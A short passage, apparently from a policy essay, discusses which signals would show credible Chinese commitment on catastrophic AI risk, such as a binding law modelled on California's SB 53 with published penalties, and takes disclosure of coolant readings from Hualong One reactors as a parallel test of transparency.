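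*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* proposes a binding Chinese law as a more demanding sign. The law would be at least as strong as SB 53, the California statute that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The paper argues that Beijing already has the tools to require safety policies, and that American leaders won't take Chinese speeches seriously while Chinese companies are less open than American ones. The law would be a stronger sign if the government then published a penalty imposed under it.

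New evidence could also come from reactors. Fuel will eventually leak in a Hualong One, which has no French partner to ask questions. If the operator published the coolant's radioactivity readings and the limit while the reactor was still running, that would be evidence against the view that Chinese operators disclose such problems only under foreign pressure.
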